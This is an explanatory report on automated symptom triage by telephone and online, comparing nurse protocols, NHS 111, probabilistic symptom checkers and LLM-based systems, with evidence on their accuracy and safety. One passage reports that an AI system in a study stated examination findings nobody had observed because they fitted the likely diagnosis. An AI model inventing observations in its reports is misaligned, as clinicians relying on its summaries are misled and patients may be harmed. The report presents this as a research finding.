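# Automated symptom triage by telephone and online for low-risk conditions, and when a human clinician must stay involved

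## What is symptom triage, and which parts of it can be automated?

Symptom triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and which service should provide it. It happens at first contact, when someone phones a doctor's surgery or health advice line, or fills in an online form. It doesn't have to produce a diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes first-contact triage in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as focused less on diagnosis than on working out what the patient is asking for and where to send them.

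Automated symptom triage hands some or all of this work to software, on the telephone, in an app or in a web chat. The complaints are mostly ordinary. *Pediatric call centers fast-track urgent care* (Schmitt, 2017) lists fever, rash, vomiting, injury and earache as the most common at a children's call centre in Colorado. Many of these turn out to be low-risk conditions, meaning complaints that usually resolve by themselves or with simple treatment, but someone must first do the hard part of triage, which is excluding the signs of serious illness.

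### A sore throat, from greeting to disposition

Suppose a man rings a nurse line on a weekday morning with a sore throat. The nurse follows Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), the manual for a set of protocols widely used at American call centres. She gives her name and title and asks how she can help. She confirms his age and phone number, then asks an open question about his throat, aiming to learn his most serious symptom within a minute. She asks briefly about chronic illness, medicines and recent hospital stays, but only where the answers could change the outcome. Then she searches for "sore throat" and opens the matching protocol, one of 268 for adults.

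The protocol is a series of yes-or-no questions that checks for life-threatening emergencies first. The public advice in the NHS's *Sore throat* follows the same order and gives a fair idea of what the questions cover. A patient who is struggling to breathe, unable to swallow, drooling, or making a high-pitched sound with each breath needs an ambulance or the emergency department. Each of these symptoms is a red flag, which is a symptom or fact that signals possible serious illness and requires escalation. Escalation means passing the patient to a clinician or to a more urgent service. A patient with a very high temperature, signs of dehydration or an immune system weakened by chemotherapy needs urgent advice or an urgent appointment. A patient whose throat is no better after a week should see a general practitioner (GP). Other patients can see a pharmacist or stay at home.

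The nurse stops asking questions after the first yes, because the doctor who examines the patient can take the rest of the history. This is why the NHS tells users of NHS 111 online, its web triage service, that more questions usually mean a less serious problem.

This caller answers no to every question, so his disposition, the outcome of triage, is self-care. Other dispositions include a pharmacy, a routine appointment, same-day care, the emergency department and an ambulance. NHS Pathways, the team behind the software on England's 111 telephone line, attaches a time frame to each. The nurse can move him to a more urgent level if something worries her, but Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content discourages moving callers to a less urgent one.

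She picks two or three pieces of advice, asks him to repeat them in his own words, and tells him to ring back if he gets worse or if his throat still hurts after a set number of days. Safety-netting is this last step of telling the patient what to watch for, and when and how to seek help again. A discharge is when the contact ends there, with self-care advice and no clinician appointment.

Under-triage directs a patient to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage directs them to more urgent care than they need. Researchers measure how well a system avoids these errors using sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care whom the system identifies, and specificity is the share of patients not needing urgent care whom it identifies as such. If 10 of 1,000 callers with sore throats need urgent care, a system that identifies 9 of them has a sensitivity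 of 90%. If it also sends 198 of the other 990 to urgent care, its specificity is 80%. Either figure is of little use alone, because a system that sent everybody to hospital would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity. Many studies obtain these figures from vignettes, which are invented written cases used to test a clinician or a system without putting a patient at risk.

### Four tasks under one name

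The term "AI triage" is used loosely. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to systems that collect information from patients and recommend a level of urgency or a route to care, "with or without clinician oversight". The paper also cites research in British general practice that found seven uses for AI, including follow-up questions, prioritisation, self-help information and automatic booking. Most of this work falls into four tasks: collecting the history, ranking urgency, routing or booking, and discharge. A service can automate any one of them and leave the others to people.

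Errors in collecting the history are the hardest to detect afterwards. If the man with the sore throat is having chemotherapy and nobody asks, even a faultless ranking rule will send him home, and so will a careful doctor who reads a summary that omits the chemotherapy. A web form records only what it has a box for, but nurses have some protection because they can hear the patient. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content tells them to listen to a child's breathing over the phone, and to bring in anyone who sounds very sick or weak even if the answer to every protocol question is negative.

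Triage can rank a patient's condition as less urgent than it is (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). Under-triage harms only the patient, who may be diagnosed late or spend the night at home when they needed hospital care. Over-triage sends a patient on an unnecessary trip, and over millions of contacts these trips fill emergency departments. Designers tend to accept a good deal of over-triage to avoid under-triage. Shaw and colleagues note that the NHS 111 algorithms may send patients to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited.

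Routing starts once the urgency is settled. On Sweden's 1177 nurse line, according to *Observational study of the implementation of telephone advice nursing in Sweden*, the nurse gets an urgency level from the software and then searches a catalogue of local services for one that is open and takes that kind of patient. NHS 111 call handlers in England do much the same with a national Directory of Services, according to HUC's *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action*. When routing fails, the patient usually finds out because the clinic is shut or has no appointments, which makes the error easier to catch, but it can still cause harm. *Modelling NHS England 111 demand for primary care services* reports that about 55% of 111 calls end in a referral to primary care, but only 47.6% of those callers contacted primary care first afterwards. Some probably recovered or changed their minds.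 Others may go to an emergency department instead, in which case assigning the correct urgency level has helped very little.

A patient sent to a pharmacist, a GP or a hospital meets another professional who may notice a triage mistake, but a discharged patient has only his own judgement and whatever he remembers of the safety-netting advice. *Satisfaction and patient outcomes*, a 2001 survey of an American nurse line, found that of 12,037 callers who reported following self-care advice, 11.5% went on to book an office visit and 1.5% used an emergency room. Roughly one in eight therefore sought further care after discharge, though the figures cannot separate bad triage from illness that simply got worse.

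Services also differ widely in how often they discharge patients. Schmitt reports that the Colorado nurses gave home-care advice alone on 52% of calls in their first four years. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that 13.8% of calls to the NHS 111 telephone line in September 2018 ended without a recommendation to use another service. For NHS 111 online, *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports a self-care share of 8% of 661,987 completed sessions in April 2024. The Colorado calls came from parents ringing about children after hours, while the NHS 111 services cover patients of nearly all ages, so the gap doesn't measure skill. But discharge rates do affect how much work automation can save, because software that almost never discharges anyone leaves nearly all the work to other services.

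### Where the clinician stands

Whichever tasks the software takes, a clinician can stand in one of four places.

In prior review, a clinician checks each disposition before the patient receives it. According to Shaw and colleagues, AI-enabled triage in the NHS currently works this way. Software sorts and prioritises requests, and final decisions are subject to human review.

In live supervision, a clinician is available during the contact. On the NHS 111 telephone line, for example, advisers without clinical training ask the questions, and clinicians can advise them or take over the call, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*. In complex cases, the clinician speaks to the patient by direct transfer or calls back later, according to *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*. The software has one module for clinicians only, which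 NHS Pathways' *How it works* describes as a way to validate earlier assessments and handle calls too complex for an adviser to triage safely.

In a retrospective audit, a clinician checks all dispositions, or a sample of them, after patients have received them. The Colorado centre records every call and reviews a selection each month. In 2003 its medical director, Barton Schmitt, told DeHaan, editor of the trade magazine *AnswerStat*, that any report of an under-referral led to a complete review, including listening to the recording. Such an audit improves the protocol for later callers but usually comes too late to help the caller whose case prompted it.

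In the remaining arrangement, a clinician is available only on request. NHS 111 online is a stricter variant. The software offers a nurse callback if the user's answers indicate a need for one, and the NHS tells users that they cannot request a callback themselves.

In autonomous triage, the patient receives and acts on a disposition that no clinician has checked. Shaw and colleagues call fully automated triage an ambitious vision that is not yet widespread in the NHS, which is accurate for systems built on machine learning but a little misleading for other systems. In April 2024, 51,683 NHS 111 online sessions ended in self-care, and in these the website applied fixed rules and gave the user the answer directly. A 111 telephone call that no clinician joins also meets the definition, even though a person reads out the questions. The newer proposal is to use software that composes its own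 questions during the session, also without a clinician checking the result.

### From nurse lines to chat systems

Over time, telephone triage protocols have largely passed to people with less and less medical expertise. Stanford Health Policy's *All SHP Multimedia* dates the first recorded medical help by telephone to 1879, but written protocols came a century later. In the mid-1970s, researchers in Boston gave algorithms to "health assistants" with no medical training. Schmitt recounts that the assistants advised 60% of callers to seek urgent care, compared with 44% for callers who spoke to doctors and nurses. The trial showed that lay staff could follow an algorithm but tended to over-triage.

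Schmitt was collecting protocols for children's complaints in the same years. By 1978 he had more than 180, and he told DeHaan that the leading medical publishers all turned the book down because it was "heresy" to suggest that nurses could triage calls. It was published in 1980. The Colorado call centre opened in 1988, and work on a software version began in 1994. According to Stanford Health Policy, by 1997 the United States had more than 500 nurse triage systems serving 35 million people.

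In 1998 England launched NHS Direct, a national 24-hour telephone line staffed by nurses. *Barriers and facilitators to using NHS Direct* describes it as part of a move towards self-care. By 2009 it was taking over 5 million calls a year, according to *A cost-minimisation study of 1,001 NHS Direct users*. Its successor, NHS 111, started in 2010 and spread across the country from 2013. It used lay advisers instead of nurses at the first step, and received over 19 million calls in 2019/20.

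Web symptom checkers then removed the adviser. By 2003, over 20 American hospitals had Schmitt's self-care guides on their websites, and NHS 111 online followed in 2017, using the same algorithm as the telephone line. The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can converse freely by chat or voice. Under the NHS's ten-year plan, AI in the NHS App would help triage non-urgent requests.

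### Why services want it, and why "low-risk" comes last

The pressures that motivate triage are decades old. *Quality telephone medicine. Training and triage* (1990) surveyed the heads of children's departments at American health maintenance organisations, who complained of overloaded lines, staffing, and the strain of night calls that were not emergencies. British practices now speak of the "8am rush", when patients all ring at once for the day's appointments, and MDDUS's *Safe telephone triage* describes plans to replace the engaged tone with a numbered queue. Moving online has not removed the demand. Alamoudi and colleagues report that online requests to English general practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, while the workforce has not kept pace.

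Nurse triage is hard to scale to high call volumes. One Colorado nurse could take six calls an hour, or 42 in a shift. At that rate, the 1.27 million calls that NHS 111 received in September 2018 would have filled about 30,000 nurse shifts. Software can respond at any hour and to everyone at once.

Automating low-risk calls and leaving the rest to clinicians is difficult because it is hard to tell at the start of a call which kind it is. Giannouchos, Ukert and Wright (2024), in *Concordance in Medical Urgency Classification of Discharge Diagnoses and Reasons for Visit*, examined how well patients' complaints indicate urgency, using a national sample representing 190.7 million adult visits to American emergency departments. They used a standard algorithm that gives each final diagnosis a probability of being an emergency, a non-emergency and so on. For each complaint that patients arrived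 with, they then averaged those probabilities over all the diagnoses it had led to. They could place 53.9% of visits in a single urgency category with 75% probability using the diagnosis, but only 12.4% using the complaint. A diagnosis of headache was 77.9% likely to be a non-emergency, but a patient who came in complaining of headache had only a 45.6% chance of being one. They also cite earlier research in which almost 90% of visits that proved non-urgent began with the same complaint as an emergency.

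People who go to an emergency department are sicker than people who ring about a sore throat, so the study's proportions will not apply to callers. The study also used only the initial complaint, without the follow-up questions that triage adds. This second limitation matters more, because those questions establish whether a sore throat is low-risk.

Patients cannot do the sorting themselves either. Researchers asked parents who rang the Colorado centre in 2004 what they had planned to do. Nurses rated 15% of the calls from parents who had planned to stay at home as urgent, and two-thirds of the calls from those who had planned to go to an emergency or urgent care department as not urgent. The nurses' ratings can be wrong, but the errors in both directions are too large to leave the first sorting to callers. A person or software therefore has to triage every call before any can be classed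 as low-risk. If software does this, it handles all callers, including the rare one whose airway is closing.

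## How does an automated system turn a caller's words into a decision?

An automated triage system must collect facts from a caller and then turn them into a disposition. The four main designs are a fixed tree of questions, a symptom checker that calculates probabilities, a free conversation with an LLM, and an LLM that follows a written guideline.

A hypothetical caller helps to compare them. She is 52, has been vomiting since the morning and takes ibuprofen for back pain. Her vomit is brown and gritty. Vomit that looks like coffee grounds can be partly digested blood, and ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed, so she needs to go to hospital. She doesn't know this and thinks last night's curry made her ill.

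### Fixed question trees

The Schmitt-Thompson protocols are ordered lists of questions that start with emergencies and stop at the first yes. NHS Pathways also rules out the most serious problems first.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) quotes a question from the adult protocols that fits this caller: does the vomit contain red blood or black "coffee ground" material, other than a few red streaks that appeared only once? If she answers no to every earlier question and yes to this one, the questions stop and she gets the disposition attached to it.

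For this to work, she must be on the right protocol and understand the question. If she starts with "my stomach hurts", the nurse or the software may open a protocol for abdominal pain, which has different questions. If a web form shortens the question to "Is there blood in your vomit?", she will say no, because she has seen brown bits and no blood. The later questions are about milder problems and are unlikely to correct the mistake, so she may be advised to care for herself at home.

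In other protocols, each answer determines the next question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) turned 100 such flowcharts from an American Medical Association family guide into software in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*. The one for abdominal pain starts with whether the patient has had similar bouts before. An early wrong answer can do more damage in a branching protocol than in an ordered list, because it may lead to a branch that leaves out the important question.

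Both kinds of tree always give the same disposition for the same answers. A reviewer can also find the exact question that determined the disposition, which is harder with the other designs.

### Symptom checkers that calculate probabilities

A probabilistic symptom checker keeps a list of possible conditions and revises the probability of each after every answer. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a condition by a likelihood ratio:

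new odds = old odds × (how often people with the condition give this answer ÷ how often people without it do)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1 in 100 adults who report vomiting has a bleeding stomach, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that 60% of people with a bleed describe coffee-ground vomit, and 1% of people without one do. A yes from the caller multiplies the odds by 60, which raises the probability of a bleed to about 38%. A no multiplies the odds by about 0.4, which lowers the probability to about 0.4%.

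Even after a yes, she is probably not bleeding. The checker sends her to hospital because it accounts for a condition's danger as well as its probability. The designers have to set the threshold for sending a caller to hospital, and a 0.4% chance of a bleed might fall on either side of it.

This design is less easily thrown off by a wrong answer. If she says no to blood but yes to ibuprofen and black stools, the odds rise again. The checker can also choose the next question whose answer would change the probabilities most. But the result depends on the figures in the database, and the simplest version of the method treats every answer as independent evidence, even when two symptoms usually occur together.

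Infermedica sells software of this kind to nurse call centres. In *When AI picks up*, Orzechowski (2025) claims on the company's behalf that the software collects four times as many symptoms per interview as rule-based protocols, but collecting more symptoms does not necessarily lead to better dispositions. Janiszewski and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison on vignettes in which a commercial engine was about as accurate as rule-based telephone protocols and equally safe, but Orzechowski co-wrote the comparison.

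### Free conversation with an LLM

An LLM in free conversation receives written instructions and the conversation so far, and generates the next thing to say. It produces both its questions and its final advice this way, without a list of questions or a table of probabilities.

An LLM could handle the vomiting caller very well. It asks her to describe what has been happening, she mentions brown bits, and it asks whether they look like coffee grounds and what medicines she takes. A web form with a badly worded question would have missed all of that. The LLM could also focus on the curry, asking whether anyone else who ate it is ill, checking for fever, and telling her to sip water and rest. These questions are sensible, but nothing in the design forces the LLM to ask about blood.

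Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested live conversation of this sort. Ten resident doctors played patients in 20 outpatient cases over a video link and scored each consultation afterwards. They knew when they were talking to a physician, but not which AI system they were talking to. The August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's general-purpose voice model, scored 55% for triage and 20% for red flags, while three primary care physicians scored 92% and 87%. Each score is the percentage of marks earned on a checklist written for each case, not the percentage of emergencies caught. Google funded the study and was testing a rival system in it.

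That rival, AI co-clinician, matched the physicians on triage at 92% but scored only 67% for red flags. It can send a patient to the right place without taking a thorough history. With unstable angina, for example, it tended to end the conversation early and insist that the patient go to the emergency room. In the depression case, it failed to screen properly for self-harm, even though the patient's safety depends on that screening.

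AI co-clinician splits the work between two LLM agents. A "Talker" speaks with the patient, while a "Clinical Planner" tracks what the patient has said and guides what the Talker asks next. Without the Planner, scores fell in every category, with some of the largest drops in history-taking and red flags. A general-purpose voice model seems to need some outside structure to take a safe history, though newer models may need less.

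When LLMs work from a finished note, they tend to err in the opposite direction, toward too much urgency. Janiszewski and colleagues gave 566 written notes to GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, without any guideline. It chose a more urgent disposition than the reference answer in 44% of cases and a less urgent one in 10%. This is probably because a finished note already contains the vital facts, such as coffee-ground vomit, and the model only has to judge how urgent they are, which it does cautiously. In a conversation, it has to ask for those facts first.

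Running the model several times does not solve the problem. Over ten runs on the same 50 notes, the model's urgency level changed at least once for 10 notes and was wrong every time for 12.

### LLMs that follow a written guideline

The Automated LLM-based Medical Triage System (ALLMTS) uses an LLM to read the short note that a nurse writes during a call, and ordinary code to make the triage decision. Vstorm, a Polish software company, built it on 314 Schmitt-Thompson guidelines for adults who call after hours. One test note describes a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour earlier, making her drop a pan. The weakness was gone within five minutes.

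First, the LLM extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling. A search program then compares the note with the guideline titles and keeps the 50 closest matches. The LLM picks one of these guidelines and answers every question in it with yes or no.

The code then combines the parts of compound questions, applies exceptions such as the one for a few red streaks, and takes the disposition from the first question answered yes, as a nurse would. If that question links to a more suitable guideline, the code switches to it and the LLM answers the new questions. The correct disposition for the woman whose arm was weak is to go to the emergency department now, even though her arm works again.

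The content team behind the Schmitt-Thompson protocols created the 566 test notes. Each note tests one question in one guideline. An LLM drafted the notes, nurse editors corrected them, and a panel of five triage nurses validated them. Janiszewski and colleagues compared ALLMTS with the same GPT-5.2 model used in three simpler ways: alone, with web search, and with the text of the selected guideline pasted into its prompt.

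| Method | Correct, 50 notes | Under-triage | Over-triage | Correct, all 566 notes | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 98% | 2% | 0% | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| LLM with the guideline pasted in | 94% | 0% | 6% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| LLM with web search | 38% | 14% | 48% | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| LLM alone | 42% | 14% | 44% | 47% | 10% | 44% |

The nurse panel chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time on the 50 notes, and ALLMTS chose it on 49 of them (98%). The difference is fewer than two cases, which is too small to show that ALLMTS is better than the nurses.

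The gap between ALLMTS and the LLM alone is much larger, but it understates the LLM's ability to triage. The model had to match one rulebook's dispositions without access to the rulebook. When it had to choose among only five levels of urgency, its accuracy on the full set rose from 47% to 67%. Adding the guideline to the prompt raised its accuracy on the original dispositions to 90%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding the right guideline. Answering the questions one by one adds about five points and leaves a record of which answer determined the disposition.

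There is good reason to doubt that ALLMTS would reach 95% accuracy on live calls. The developer tested its own system on notes that the guidelines' owner wrote to fit the guidelines, and Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. When they tested ALLMTS on two sets of vignettes from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. More than half of the errors in the 41% set were cases in which ALLMTS gave no answer. Clinical experts judged that the vignettes lacked detail and that a triage nurse would have needed to ask another question.

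Real callers leave things out too, and ALLMTS cannot ask them questions. It treats anything missing from the note as a "no." If a nurse forgets to describe the vomit, ALLMTS will record that there was no blood. Vstorm is working on an interactive version that would mark such answers as unknown, then ask the caller or hand the case to a nurse. That version matters more for automated triage than the one with the published score.

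TriageMD, a flowchart system that Liu and colleagues described in November 2025, converses with patients only in typed English. One LLM agent selects a flowchart, another interprets each reply, and a third words the next question. If a patient answers "No, this is the first time" when asked about earlier bouts of pain, the interpreting agent records a definite no and the program moves on. If the reply is vague, the program asks again. If no flowchart fits, it tells the patient to seek medical attention.

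The system was weakest at choosing the flowchart. It picked the right one for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements, and often confused symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients the three closest matches, because a simple similarity search included the right flowchart in its top three 95.29% of the time. Patients would then have to choose between similar flowcharts themselves, such as those for chest pain and shortness of breath, which is not clearly safer.

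TriageMD handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably, meaning that it either accepted the correct answer or asked again. When replies were vague but leaned towards yes or no, it accepted the correct answer immediately only 23% of the time and otherwise mostly asked for confirmation. This is a sensible precaution, but it could lengthen the conversation. The program misread 1.89% of short replies such as "Nope" and moved on with the wrong answer, compared with 0.35% of more detailed replies.

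Small error rates also add up over a series of questions. If each reply had an independent 0.9% chance of a mistake, about 91% of patients would get through ten questions without one. Including the chance of starting on the wrong flowchart lowers that to about 77%. This estimate is rough, since some mistakes would not change the disposition. But the tests covered flowchart selection and individual replies separately, and other LLMs wrote all the patients' lines.

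ALLMTS produces a disposition that researchers can score, but it cannot question the patient. TriageMD can, but its published accuracy figures do not cover the final disposition.

### What the telephone adds

A telephone system needs several more components, usually arranged in what engineers call a cascade. A speech recogniser turns the caller's voice into text, and a turn-taking program detects when the caller has finished speaking. An LLM, sometimes using a separate triage engine, generates the reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. The system often ends by transferring the call. Infermedica's telephone agent follows this pattern, with the company's probabilistic engine guiding the questions. It interviews callers before a nurse picks up and gives the nurse a summary. Orzechowski says that it can save three or four minutes on calls that usually take 11 to 15, but this is a vendor's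 estimate, and a nurse who has to check the summary may lose some of that time.

Newer speech-to-speech models skip the transcript and work on the sound directly. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 voice systems, suggests that these models are more dependable at basic tasks. In the test, three speech-to-speech systems correctly finished 95% to 99% of clean calls, while seven cascades finished 66% to 97%. The speech-to-speech systems also verified the caller's identity more often, in 83% to 93% of calls compared with 60% to 89%. A triage line also has to verify identity if it books appointments or opens patient records.

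The gap between speech and text is wider on harder tasks. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with noise, accents and natural turn-taking, while a text model completed 85%. None of the tasks was medical, so these figures are not error rates for triage, but they mean that a system tested in text can perform much worse by telephone.

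Turn-taking causes some of the trouble. According to *IHBench* (2026), interruptions are the norm when a voice agent guides people through a structured task. On a triage call, the vomiting woman might remember two questions later that she has also had black stools, or correct "since this morning" to "since yesterday". Voice agents handle such changes badly. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), three of five agents followed a changed request at most 30% of the time.

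Agents also interrupt callers. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026), a review of noise tests, reports that the agent with the highest completion rate in the realistic *τ-Voice* conditions also interrupted most often. A caller who is short of breath has to pause mid-sentence, and an agent that mistakes the pause for the end of her turn will cut her off. Asking her to repeat herself does not fully solve the problem, because the agent may still fail to use her answer.

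### Misheard words

Engineers usually judge speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Every word counts equally, so missing an "um" raises the error rate as much as missing a "not". Behling (2026), in *MedWER*, notes that a transcript can be 95% correct and still swap one drug for another.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well word error rate tracks clinical harm. Clinicians reviewed 298 patient utterances that contained transcription errors and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient. Some utterances came from real calls by Dora, an automated agent that rings patients after cataract surgery, and the rest came from mock GP consultations. Most errors would not have changed the clinicians' understanding, and word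 error rate was a poor guide to which ones would. An error that turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't" barely affects the score. The researchers, several of whom work for Dora's maker, chose the utterances because they contained errors, so the study does not measure how often live calls go wrong.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) traced transcription errors through to the triage decision. They played 272 simulated consultations to a speech recogniser and gave the transcripts to an LLM, which wrote a structured note and chose one of three triage levels. They then repeated the process with background noise. Even with clean audio, 19% of the consultations contained at least one negation error in a clinical detail, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". Mild steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes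 that an LLM judge rated unsafe. With other people talking in the background at the lowest volume tested, the share of consultations with negation errors rose to 35%, and the share of notes rated unsafe rose from 14% to 67%.

The triage level was much more stable. It matched the level from clean audio in 92% of those consultations, and the background talk caused new under-triage in 2.2%. This is somewhat reassuring for a service that uses only the triage level, but a nurse who takes over the call and relies on the note is more exposed to errors. The consultations were also full interviews by a human, averaging over 11 minutes. A short automated call would give the LLM less other information to offset a misheard answer.

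Some errors make patients seem more ill than they are, and others less ill. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, "two hours" of pain became "two days", which can make an emergency look less urgent. They reduced unsafe output in heavy noise by requiring the LLM to quote the transcript for every important claim and deleting claims without a matching quote. This removes details the LLM invented but not words the recogniser misrecognised, because those words are in the transcript too. To catch them, the agent would have to read the answer back to the caller.

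Speech recognition errors are especially likely in drug names. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of a telephone assistant for patients, general-purpose Arabic recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong in medication names. The developer runs several recognisers at once and identifies the drug by a vote among their outputs.

Accents have a similar effect. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, studied conversational English from speakers in India, Indonesia and Latin America for a language-learning service. Their system initially recognised 53% to 55% of names and other specific terms, and 80% to 85% after training on suitable speech. Developers can therefore close much of the gap if they have recordings of the people who will call. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) cites research that found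 errors disproportionately affected people with non-native accents, speech disorders or psychiatric conditions. In triage, unclear speech can itself be the symptom. Slurring is a warning sign of stroke, and that sign is lost if the recogniser transcribes slurred speech as a clean sentence.

When someone calls about another person, the system also has to work out whom each detail describes. If a man says, "She can't keep anything down, and I'm diabetic," the system has to record the diabetes as his, not hers. Liu and colleagues wrote their simulated children's cases in a parent's voice, with openings such as "My daughter keeps coughing at night", but a single clear sentence does not test whether a system confuses the caller with the patient. A second voice in the room makes this harder. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the transcript for a patient with an ankle ache included the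 words "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug that the patient had never mentioned.

### Breathing, rashes and video

A cascade gives its LLM the caller's words as text, without the sound of her voice. Shah and colleagues warn that in typed chat, a patient whose chronic lung disease has flared up may never mention being severely short of breath, which a clinician on a video call would notice at once. A telephone cascade can miss the same symptom, whereas a nurse can hear that a caller is unable to finish a sentence.

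Speech-to-speech models could in principle detect audible symptoms, such as a cough, directly from the call. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026) inserted recorded coughs into simulated consultations to train a model to notice a cough that the patient does not mention. But GPT-Realtime also receives sound directly, and its score of 20% for red flags suggests that access to the audio is not enough.

An ordinary telephone call cannot show a rash or a swollen joint, but video can. Using video, AI co-clinician recognised the skin lesions of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease, on an actor's knuckles. It also spotted poor inhaler technique and coached the patient through the correct steps. Overall, it scored 51% for physical examination, compared with 73% for the physicians and 18% for GPT-Realtime, which could only request still images from the video. The test conditions were favourable, with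 quiet rooms, laptops and patients played by doctors who knew how to follow instructions.

Some of AI co-clinician's mistakes would be hard to spot from its summary. When an actor playing a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, the system identified the pain as higher up. It also reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently because they fitted the likely diagnosis. Shah and colleagues call this "contextual completion" and recommend that such systems label every finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred. A nurse who takes over the call would then know which findings to check.

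## How safe is telephone triage by nurses and call handlers?

Nurses and call handlers also make triage mistakes, so a fair test of software compares its mistakes with theirs. *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers et al., 2011) reviewed 34 studies of people who rang for medical help when ordinary surgeries were closed. The studies were published between 1989 and 2009, mostly in the United States or Britain. The reviewers called a decision unsafe if it could harm the patient through under-triage. Some studies followed real callers, while others used simulated patients, who ring with an invented illness without the staff knowing it is invented.

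| Callers | Studies | Average share of safe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All real callers | 10 | 97% |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 | 89% |
| Simulated patients with highly urgent problems | 10 | 46% |

The 97% figure is a poor measure of how well staff recognise serious illness. Most callers are not seriously ill, and the reviewers counted over-triage of real callers as safe, so a caller with a cold is counted as safely triaged almost whatever the nurse decides. Suppose that 5 in every 100 callers are seriously ill and the service recognises only 46% of them. It would miss 2.7 callers in 100 and still be rated safe for 97.3%, so the top and bottom rows of the table could describe the same service.

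The mix of callers can't explain the whole gap, though, because real callers with urgent problems did much better than simulated ones. Huibers and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how researchers judge the calls. They set the right answer for a simulated patient in advance and count any departure from it as an error, whereas experts often review a real patient's call afterwards, when several decisions may look reasonable and hindsight can bias them. The simulated cases were also few, and some were complex. Six of the ten studies using simulated patients tested emergency departments and urgent care centres, which may handle calls differently from an out-of-hours line.

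The reviewers suggest that studies of real patients are more valid, but they also think a simulated patient's report may be more objective than a medical record. The true figure for urgent callers is probably between 46% and 89%. Results also vary widely around the averages, from 9% to 100% in studies using simulated patients.

Two Dutch studies from the simulated group show more clearly what goes wrong. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (Derkx, Rethans and colleagues, 2008), simulated patients called each of 17 out-of-hours centres three times with each of seven cases, making 357 calls. Staff asked on average only 21% of the questions required by the researchers' standard and reached the right outcome in 58% of calls. Safety-netting advice was poor at every centre. In *Safety of telephone triage in general practitioner cooperatives* (Giesen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2007),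 which also used simulated patients, triage nurses judged urgency correctly in 69% of cases and underestimated it in 19%.

Software that follows a fixed question tree should be able to prevent skipped questions, since it presents every question on the caller's path. But the Dutch staff also misjudged some of the answers they got, and asking more questions would not have helped with that.

Most triage errors do not end in serious harm. Huibers and colleagues note that patients who feel uneasy often seek help again, and that most conditions worsen slowly enough to leave time to correct the error. Across four studies, the rate of under-referral followed by a hospital admission ranged from 0.2% to 5.2%. Estimates of the error rate depend heavily on how error is defined. One nurse line recorded risk incidents in 0.023% of calls, while researchers studying another out-of-hours service judged that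 22% of calls could have threatened patient safety.

### Does triage reduce the work that follows?

*Telephone triage for management of same-day consultation requests in general practice* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2014) reports the ESTEEM trial, which randomly assigned 42 British practices to one of three arrangements for patients who rang wanting to see a GP that day. In 13 practices a GP rang the patient back, usually within an hour or two. In 15 a nurse did so, using decision-support software. The other 14 kept their usual booking arrangements. The trial included 20,990 patients, and the researchers counted every primary care and emergency department contact over the next 28 days for the 16,211 whose records they could analyse.

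| | GP triage | Nurse triage | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient in 28 days | 2.65 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Average cost per patient | £75.21 | £75.68 | £75.41 |
| Emergency admission within 7 days | 59 patients | 69 patients | 52 patients |
| Deaths within 7 days | 5 | 2 | 1 |

After adjustment, GP triage raised the number of contacts by 33% and nurse triage by 48%, including the triage call itself. About 93% of the GP group and 89% of the nurse group had a triage call. Excluding those calls, patients had roughly 1.72 contacts each with GP triage, 1.92 with nurse triage and 1.91 with usual care, so the nurse's call saved almost no other contacts. Nurse triage did shift work away from doctors, reducing face-to-face GP consultations by 20%. GP triage reduced them by 39%, but the GPs spent much of that time on the telephone instead.

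Only 8% of the patients triaged by a nurse, and 21% of those triaged by a GP, had no further primary care contact within 28 days and no hospital admission in the first week. These patients had all asked for a same-day appointment, so they were harder to satisfy with advice than people who ring a general health line. Even so, the trial suggests that software could lower the cost of the triage call, which was £14.03 with a GP and £7.62 with a nurse, without reducing the number of appointments that follow.

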